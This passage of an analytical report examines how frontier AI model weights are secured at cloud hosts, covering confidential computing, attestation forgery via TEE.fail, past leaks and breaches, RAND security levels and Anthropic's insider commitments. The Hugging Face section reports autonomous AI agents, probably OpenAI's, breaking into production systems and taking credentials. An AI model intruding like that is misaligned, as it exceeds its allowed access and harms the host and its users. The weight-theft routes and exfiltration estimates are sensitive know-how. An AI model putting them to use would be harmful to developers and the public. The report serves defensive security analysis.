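Government customers often require a cloud separate from the one businesses use. AWS GovCloud is a set of American Regions for this purpose, and only US citizens administer it, according to AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*. That post covers models whose weights anyone can download, but AWS also offers OpenAI's closed models in GovCloud. It added GPT-5.4 to the western Region on 3 June and promised that customers' data would stay inside GovCloud (AWS, 2026). Two of the three GPT-5.6 models followed in August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

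If prompts cannot leave GovCloud, the model has to run inside it, so these launches put additional copies of OpenAI's weights under a different group of administrators. The copies so far seem to be of less sensitive models. The August announcement did not include Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and none of the 17 Regions AWS lists for Astra is in GovCloud.

Anthropic advises customers who need certain government security approvals, including two of the US Defense Department's levels for sensitive but unclassified work, to use Bedrock instead of Claude Platform on AWS. The customers with the strictest requirements therefore use the service that Amazon operates and Anthropic cannot access. Google says its version of Claude meets FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. That approval covers a set of security controls and does not by itself mean that the government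 has a separate copy of the weights.

A classified cloud region with no internet connection cannot forward requests to a developer, so any model there has to arrive as a complete set of weights, with the code and keys to run it. The developer may be unable to check on its model afterwards, since only staff with security clearance could visit the machines.

If a version installed on a customer's own premises contained the model, the customer would be a host with physical custody of the weights, and the developer would have to protect them with encryption and sealed hardware. If it contained only a gateway, requests would still travel to a cloud and the customer would not hold the weights. The GovCloud launches do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has supplied weights for classified regions, Microsoft's government cloud or customers' own buildings, so there may be more hosts than the commercial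 catalogues suggest.

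## Experiments on whether a cloud host can be kept from reading the weights

A developer that puts its weights on another company's machines usually has to trust that company not to read them. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The host would still own, power and repair the machine but could not read the model running on it.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), sets out a general design for running a model on a host the developer does not trust. According to the paper, the chips still have to work on decrypted weights because methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models.

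### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer first encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the host, which can store and back up the file but not use it. At this stage the developer must trust everyone who handled the weights before encryption. A forgotten unencrypted copy, such as a training checkpoint, would make the later steps pointless.

The host then starts a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the operating system and the hypervisor. A small program that will load the model runs inside it. The developer has to trust that the processor's maker built the isolation properly and that the program is safe. If the host alone compiled the program, a hidden function could send the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the host and the developer each compile it from the same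 source code and check that the resulting files are identical.

Attestation is a signed proof of what code is running. As the machine starts, its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The hardware then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The developer depends on that key staying secret, because anyone who obtained it could sign a false fingerprint.

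The TEE sends a key service the signed proof and a temporary public key it has created. If the signature and fingerprint are right, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but can't read it, because only the TEE has the matching private key.

The developer also has to trust whoever runs the key service. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but according to the paper, the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account with that cloud could do the same by editing one policy. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, but then has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. It can also put the service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory.

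Finally, the TEE decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators. Recent Nvidia chips have a protected mode in which the TEE encrypts the weights again before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them in its private memory. The developer therefore has to trust Nvidia as well as the processor's maker. With accelerators that lack such a mode, the weights cross the link unencrypted, and their safety depends on the processor or the host's hypervisor preventing anyone else from accessing the accelerator.

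### Anthropic's design still relies on the host

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published with the paper, describes a version the company was developing for itself. Claude runs on several kinds of accelerators, and not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Anthropic therefore proposed putting a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine, between the accelerators and the rest of its serving software.

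The loader presents itself to the serving software as a "virtual accelerator". It decrypts the weights and passes them only to the real chips. It runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the serving software can change daily without putting the weights at risk, because it never has access to them unencrypted.

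This would help against an intruder who broke into Anthropic's serving software or a single dishonest engineer, but much less against the host. Anthropic wrote that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators was not yet well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its computing providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. A host that wanted the weights could attack through either.

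Anthropic called the post a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict what the company would build. Anthropic was also considering encryption-key services run by independent parties and limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold decrypted weights.

### The clouds' own systems

Amazon makes the broadest promise. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no AWS employee or system has any way to log in to the physical hosts of its rented Nitro machines or to read their memory. AWS also says its key service gives operators no technical means to reach customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted that such restrictions are difficult for outsiders to verify, but that the security firm NCC Group had checked Amazon's claims about Nitro in 2023.

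The same approach now covers the models Amazon sells. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models, which would include Claude and OpenAI's models, run on Mantle, the inference engine that staff cannot sign in to.

Amazon designs the hardware behind Mantle's signed attestations, so the attestations mainly let Amazon check its own systems. To protect its weights from Amazon, a developer would have to do its own check of the attestation and then release a key that Amazon doesn't control. AWS's description of Mantle doesn't include this step.

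Google has tested dividing these roles among companies. In a July 2025 review of Confidential Space, Google's product for running protected programs, NCC Group (2025) examined a configuration in which Intel's service checked the attestation and AWS stored the protected resources. It concluded that this removed the need to implicitly trust Google. The reviewers also found several low-severity weaknesses and some problems in the operating system's kernel. An earlier NCC Group review of the product had excluded attacks by anyone with physical access to the processor.

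Google's Private AI Compute is relevant because it runs on TPUs, which Anthropic also uses. The system uses Gemini to answer requests from phones, and is meant to keep users' data as private as if the phone had done the work, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which covered the hardened TPU platform but not the platform based on AMD's confidential processors (NCC Group, 2025).

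That work shows that Google can lock down a TPU service to some degree, but not that a rival's weights would be safe from Google there. Google owns both Gemini and the machines, so it has no reason to hide the model from itself. Google said it still planned to add ways for outsiders to verify the system.

Microsoft's offer is closer to the general design. *Unlocking secure, private AI with confidential computing* (2024), an MIT Technology Review article sponsored by Microsoft and Nvidia, reported that Azure customers could rent confidential machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and check the attestation themselves. A Microsoft manager said the aim was to reduce the need to trust the host's operating system while keeping enough control to manage the device. Another said Microsoft could "see a future" in which developers protected their models this way, so this use was still an expectation in 2024.

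In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for weights that leave the developer's own servers. It lets the developer specify which hardware and software may receive the key to the weights, and withdraw permission later. Withdrawal stops new releases of the key but can't undo a copy that someone has already made.

OPAQUE said it had run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. But according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the public version's 91 tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator, so they test the protocol's logic but not the hardware.

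### What the protection costs in speed

Developers have often worried that confidential computing would slow their models. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each test with the protection on and off on one machine with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, keeping the disks, model and chips the same.

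| Task | Model size (parameters) | B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, unmodified software | 8 billion | 1 | 35–39% |
| Serving, one software feature switched off | 120 billion | 1 | About 2% |
| Serving, modified software | 72 billion | 1 | Under 1% |
| Serving, modified software | 229 billion | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Serving, modified software | 229 billion | 8 | About 3% |
| Training | 41 billion and about 43 billion | 8 | 10–13% |

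The protection barely slows the calculations. When a model runs on one chip, most of the slowdown in serving comes from exchanges between the processor and the accelerator. Encrypting the command channel, for example, raises the time needed to submit an instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 submissions for each step of an answer, the protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, it took only 1.04 times as long. When a model is spread over several chips, encrypting the traffic between them becomes the main source of delay. In training, it accounts for the entire slowdown, and batching instructions does little to reduce it.

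Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, and they assumed it was secure. Other measurements support their result, however. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100. The loss shrank when more requests were processed together and when inputs were longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on Blackwell, the B200's generation.

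Frontier models may be much larger than the ones in these tests. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold about 1.46 terabytes. The 8-bit version of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model would fit on that machine and, at the measured rate of about 10 gigabytes per second per chip, would load over the encrypted links in about 13 seconds. The 2.1-terabyte version would need a second machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They also did not test Trainium chips or TPUs, which handle much of the computing for Claude.

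If the results did carry over, the cost of protecting served models would be modest for a large developer. Anthropic spent at most about $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and 3% of that is about $70 million. Protecting training would cost much more. A penalty of 10% to 13% on the $5.9 billion Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use would come to roughly $600 million to $770 million, although not all of that spending was on training.

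### Physical access and forged proofs

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the server and root privileges (full administrator control of its operating system), according to CyberInsider. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also works on current servers.

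The attack defeated the main protections that Intel and AMD sell for confidential machines, including an additional AMD safeguard for encrypted memory. It also yielded secret attestation keys, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers forged an Intel attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's system failed too, because its attestation relies on the processor's protected virtual machine.

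A developer's key service could therefore follow every rule and still send the key to a machine whose operator can read everything. The signature would be valid, and the service could not detect that the signing key had been stolen.

Intel (2025) replied that its protection already excluded physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigations, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research. Help Net Security wrote in September 2026 that OPAQUE pointed to the research on physical attacks and did not claim to have solved the problem.

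Leaving out physical attacks is a serious gap for a developer worried about its host, because the host owns the server, employs the technicians who open it and usually controls its operating system. The omission is reasonable for a customer mainly worried about hackers on the internet. Intel's list of affected processors includes its Xeon 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid used for their speed tests, so the setup they found to cause little slowdown doesn't protect against this attack.

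A host would need to do this to only one machine. If it obtained the key to the weights there, it could decrypt any copy of the file encrypted with that key, including an ordinary backup.

Still, confidential computing makes copying the weights much harder for most of the host's staff. An administrator working remotely could no longer read them from memory, and a technician would need both root privileges and time alone with a server. AWS says it limits and records access to its data centres and requires several people to approve sensitive operations, although Amazon's own management controls these measures.

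The published results also don't necessarily apply to Nitro or Google's TPU platform, because the protections reported broken were Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's. Amazon and Google might have better physical defences, but a developer would need an independent test to know. A favourable audit may not include such a test, as NCC Group's earlier Google review excluded physical attacks.

One alternative is to secure the building as well as the chip. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with restricted physical access and one-way data links. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It concedes that limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use, so they would not replace the ordinary cloud regions where companies sell access to Claude and GPT models.

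### Do frontier weights at partner clouds have this protection?

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly that confidential computing protects Claude's weights at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The closest it has come was in a November 2025 exchange about Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Habryka argued that a team at a cloud company could extract the weights with a senior executive's backing, because the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

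Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its required protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships, and he did not name a technique. His answer is consistent with confidential computing, but also with contracts, audits and tight limits on who can log in. Habryka took the design paper as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. That is plausible, since Anthropic's own post described unfinished work, but Anthropic wrote that post five months before the exchange and may have built more since.

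The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. AWS's description of Mantle covers OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and Azure has confidential machines that OpenAI could use. Neither shows whether OpenAI checks an attestation before its weights are decrypted, or who holds the decryption key.

Cohere, a smaller developer, documents a working service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs models in confidential virtual machines whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. Cohere's *Security Model* gives the goal as protecting customers' prompts and answers, but the same barrier should also hide weights in that memory. The service suggests that commercial use of confidential virtual machines is feasible, at least for Cohere's own models.

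Other suppliers still describe parts of this protection as plans. Nvidia wrote that frontier developers protect their models by selling access through cloud APIs, and proposed confidential computing as a way to install the models on customers' premises instead. CoreWeave, which has computing contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in October 2026 that customers could keep the encryption keys to their stored data. For data being processed, it said only that it "intends" to extend Nvidia's confidential computing across processors, accelerators and the links between them, starting with selected bare-metal servers.

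Even a complete system for serving models would leave the copies on ordinary training machines exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put training outside the scope of their main design.

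## Recorded leaks and breaches at organisations trusted with models

Developers cannot yet rely on hardware alone to stop a host from accessing their weights, so they depend on the organisations that receive the weights to protect them. At least two models have leaked through recipients that their developers had approved.

### LLaMA and the approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved them case by case and let them download the weights. The next month a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the model. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Only approved recipients were supposed to have the files, so the copy probably came from one of them or from someone who had taken it from them.

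Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described LLaMA as the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public. Some 4chan users claimed to be running it on their own machines, and someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own code page for the model. Meta could choose the recipients of its next model more carefully or ask websites to remove links, but it could not recall the leaked copies. That June, Senator Hawley (2023) and a colleague wrote to ask Meta how it was changing its policies in response to LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

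### Mistral's early-access customer

In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the company's early-access customers had leaked it.

Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. But it was still valuable. The Decoder reported that in early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly available model, and that in one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

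The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify a copy but doesn't stop anyone from running it. Mistral had also quantised the model, rounding its parameters to make the file smaller. If the "70B" in its name means 70 billion parameters, an 8-bit version would take up 70 gigabytes, small enough for an employee to carry out of the building on a memory stick. A 1.05-trillion-parameter model at the same precision would be 15 times as large.

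The Meta and Mistral leaks are only loosely comparable to a leak from a hyperscaler. Meta and Mistral gave files to outsiders to run for themselves, whereas Amazon and Google have large security teams and would lose business if a model leaked from their machines. But a single employee of one customer was able to leak Mistral's model despite Mistral's relationship with that customer, so a host with thousands of employees has to limit what each of them can copy.

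### The forged passes to Microsoft's email service

Hyperscalers have had serious breaches of their own, although the best-documented ones involved email. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to China, broke into Microsoft Exchange Online mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is unusually detailed because Microsoft cooperated with the board.

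When someone signs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass whose signature the mail servers check. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing these tokens, so it could forge them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. The group could therefore open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

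Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, but stopped altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but still did not know nine months later.

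In September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a public post that the group had most likely found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file and admitted this to the Board in November, but it did not correct the post until March 2024.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the case is weaker evidence about security at Amazon and Google. However, Google had a serious breach of its own in 2009, when intruders stole its intellectual property. Google's analysts later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group responsible.

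The known damage in 2023 was to email accounts, not model weights, but OpenAI had to host all its models on Azure at the time. In 2021, Storm-0558 had entered Microsoft's corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believed the group was looking for information about managing Azure and identifying users. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also obtained other keys and sensitive data.

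The security of encrypted weights depends on the same kind of secret. An intruder who could sign valid access tokens for the system that releases decryption keys might get a model's key as easily as intruders got messages from the mail servers.

### "No evidence" in January, source code in March

A second group of hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state. They had tried common passwords against many accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test system, but its permissions let them read the email of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal teams.

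On 19 January Microsoft (2024) wrote that there was no evidence the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. The emails included passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft.

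Microsoft's January statement may have been true when it was made. The group may have reached the source code later, or investigators may not yet have found the traces. Either way, an early statement that there is "no evidence" of access reflects only what investigators have found so far. In March Microsoft repeated that it had no evidence of a compromise of the customer-facing systems it hosted, but did not mention AI systems again. The March statement seems to cover the Azure machines that served OpenAI's models to customers, but it is less clear whether it covers any copies Microsoft kept for internal use.

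### Using a restricted model without holding it

More recent incidents have involved AI models directly, but in most of them the intruders gained use of a model but did not obtain its weights.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Members of a private group on the chat service Discord were using the model the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). Bloomberg based its report, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), on documents and an unnamed source.

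TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The group also needed details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company, to help it guess the model's online address. The group had reportedly used other unreleased Anthropic models before. Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went further.

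These accounts describe people sending requests to Mythos, not copying it, so Anthropic could stop them by cancelling the contractor's login and moving the model to another address.

Criminals also sell this kind of access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thieves who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. One thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The thief was supplying Jet Night, a service that resells stolen access for about $60 a month. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys, a risk that a reseller with its own copy of the weights would not face.

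Distillation produces an imitation of a model without copying its weights, so it gives a company more than ordinary use of the model but less than possession of it. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

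### Break-ins at smaller model hosts

Two companies that host models for others reported intrusions in 2026. One was Hugging Face, which stores models that anyone can download. It disclosed in July that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its production infrastructure, and OpenAI later found that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Theft of a public model matters little, but an intruder who altered one could affect everyone who downloads it.

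The breaches at Fireworks AI more closely resemble the situation of a frontier developer and its host. Fireworks runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone had misused its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights.

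An "incomplete model" could be a checkpoint from a customer's unfinished training run, in which case outsiders reached private weights through a host. But Fireworks mainly runs models whose weights are already public, and the affected files may have been customers' adapted versions of these. Neither account identifies the models or gives any sign that they came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The second breach began at another cloud company from which Fireworks also rented machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that intruders attacked that company on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day. A customer that had carefully checked Fireworks' own defences could still have lost data through a supplier it had never dealt with. Anthropic faces a similar problem at leased sites that involve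 several contractors.

The breach also affected Fireworks' customers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding sessions. The intruder used the key to copy the records and found other credentials in them. The intruder also used another stolen credential to place a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), drawing on Uber's account, reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data at Uber without setting off Uber's alerts.

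Fireworks' customers learned of the breaches slowly. Notion, which makes office software, first heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nearly four weeks after Fireworks discovered the first breach. Four days later, Notion learned that intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

### No confirmed theft from a hyperscaler

No theft of frontier weights from Microsoft, Amazon or Google appears to have been publicly confirmed. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. If *p* is the chance of a theft before considering the lack of reports, and *d* is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, then:

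chance of a theft, given no reports = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the lack of reports lowers the chance to about 2%. If one in ten would, the chance falls only to 18%.

For a leak like LLaMA's, *d* is close to 100%, because the leaker posts the file publicly. Frontier weights have evidently not spread from a hyperscaler in that way. Criminals who stole weights might also reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or selling access, but a government's spies would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

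The Microsoft cases suggest that a host can miss a skilled intruder for weeks and, even after finding one, may lack the records to tell what was taken. The Board heard that the email intrusion may have begun before the published date, since Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days. The developer may be no more able to detect an intruder than the host, since on Bedrock it cannot enter the accounts that hold its model.

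A host that discovered a theft might tell only the developer. Data-breach laws generally protect personal information, so the theft of a model is less likely to lead to a public notice than the theft of personal data. California's incident rule covers weight theft only if it results in death or injury. The Board also noted that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers don't need to act.

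Securities law gives developers some reason to disclose model thefts. According to press accounts, Anthropic's registration statement describes theft of its models only as a possibility. This makes it less likely that Anthropic knows of a theft, but the filing would not include one that nobody had noticed.

All these cases involve outsiders or a recipient's employee. None involves a hyperscaler secretly copying a developer's weights for its own use. Such copying would be even harder to discover, and the hyperscaler would control most of the logs that could prove it.

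## How security analyses and developers' own commitments treat cloud partners

A developer that cannot inspect its host's machines has to decide in advance how far to trust the host. In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, which gave developers and their critics a common way to discuss that decision. In November 2025 Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its public promises about its own security by keeping Claude in ordinary cloud data centres.

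### How RAND defined its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the most capable governments, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. RAND included a method if it had worked in a real attack, if several experts testified that it had worked in secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge. The experts also estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Each security level contains the defences that RAND thought necessary against one of the five groups.

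The levels are therefore based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the defences at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading government.

Anthropic had ties to the RAND study. RAND thanked Jason Clinton, who later defended Anthropic's security against Habryka's criticism, for his contribution. One co-author worked at Pattern Labs, which later wrote the confidential computing design with Anthropic.

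### Attacks through suppliers and investors

Several attack methods on RAND's list involve breaking into another company, either a supplier of services or equipment or a vendor with access to the developer's data. RAND's examples include ChaosDB, an attack on Azure that allowed outsiders to take over customers' accounts, and a 2022 breach of the login company Okta. The Okta hackers entered through one of the company's vendors and, by RAND's account, reached 366 companies.

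Other attack methods look like ordinary business. In what RAND calls an organisational leverage attack, an adversary makes a seemingly innocent investment or grant and later uses its influence to obtain access. It might, for example, promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. RAND also lists cases in which the developer's own executives approve the access, often secretly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not adversaries in this sense, but their partnerships with developers also combine money, joint work and access to technology. An outsider who sees only the contract may find it hard to distinguish such a partnership from an attack.

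RAND lists additional, less secure copies of the weights as a separate way to get around a developer's main defences, since a thief who steals one doesn't need to attack the better-protected copy.

The experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking, but very different ones about physical break-ins, supply chains and the recruitment of spies. Relying on a cloud host affects those three risks the most, so the scores are least certain for the risks that matter to cloud partners. The experts did agree that insiders were a serious threat that warranted significant effort.

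### Where an ordinary cloud region falls short

RAND found that organisations gain many protections by using modern cloud platforms, and it does not treat cloud companies as a problem at the lower security levels. It warned that a company with a small security budget that builds its own tools is more likely to add flaws than remove them. From level 3 upwards, RAND's requirements become much harder for a standard cloud to meet.

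| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Requirements for weights on a cloud company's machines |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud data centres are acceptable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Standard cloud data centres are physically secure enough; the developer encrypts the weights and either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches for them |
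| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other organisations; no third-party service with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; confidential computing; strict physical limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

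RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4 either, though a "more boutique service" might.

On a literal reading, Bedrock's ordinary Regions do not meet SL3. RAND lists AWS GovCloud as an example of a suitable network and standard AWS as an unsuitable one, but Amazon runs GPT-6 Astra outside GovCloud. RAND also calls for the developer or a specialist security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the data centre. Amazon, a third party, also runs the Bedrock accounts that contain the weights.

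That last point may be too strict. RAND allows cloud storage at SL3, so by "third-party service" it may have meant software tools and contractors, not the cloud company. RAND also described its levels as benchmarks that security teams should adapt, so Amazon could argue that a machine nobody can sign in to is as good as a separate network. If it does, someone other than Amazon should check that the alternative works.

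### Fewer copies and fewer people

Much of RAND's advice concerns how many copies of the weights exist and who can access them. At SL2, the developer should keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls are impossible without this. At SL3, employees can no longer make extra copies for convenience, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy.

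RAND also suggests limits on how many people can access the weights at SL3. Up to 20 people could copy them, up to 50 could work directly with them on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own programs on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Some of the experts wanted far fewer people to have access, perhaps the low tens, but others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

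Selling a model through several clouds makes these limits hard to apply. Bedrock copies a model into Amazon's accounts in different Regions, so any Amazon employee who can start or approve that process should count towards the limit of 20. The developer may not know who those people are. If Amazon can add a Region without asking, the developer also can't approve each copy.

A limit on outgoing data works well against a researcher at the developer but may not stop a cloud host. RAND suggests a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. It advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per parameter, because models still work fairly well at that precision. At four bits, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 525 gigabytes, which would take 150 years to copy through the limited connection and seven minutes over a 10-gigabit link in the same data centre.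 The researcher has to use the slow connection, but the host installs the cables and could use the fast one.

### The methods behind a model

RAND has since published its proposal for purpose-built secure data centres and a study of how to protect the methods behind AI models. In that study, RAND identified 44 ways to obtain such methods and set out five further security levels. The study's experts considered spying through people and exploiting ordinary carelessness in conversation highly feasible for every type of attacker.

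RAND cites a finding that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that learned a rival's algorithms could therefore save a lot of money on computing without copying the rival's model.

RAND notes that someone with access to a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to develop the model, so a host that copied the weights might learn something useful for its own models. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know the whole method. That is difficult to combine with the embedded engineers and joint chip design that the FTC found in these partnerships.

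### Anthropic's promise and the word "insider"

Developers state their commitments in safety frameworks, which specify the precautions that a model's dangerous capabilities require. RAND noted in 2024 that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

Anthropic committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under the third level, ASL-3, which was partly intended to stop people stealing the weights. Despite the similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales.

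Anthropic's promise did cover copies held by hosts, as Clinton said in his reply to Habryka. The relevant clause, quoted in a summary by Google's Gemini model that Habryka posted in the discussion, required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

The policy was much less clear about a host's staff. According to the passages quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, but it did not define "insider".

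Anthropic added this exclusion by amending a footnote on 14 May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so after the change Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment covered less than SL3 on insider threats.

### The argument on LessWrong

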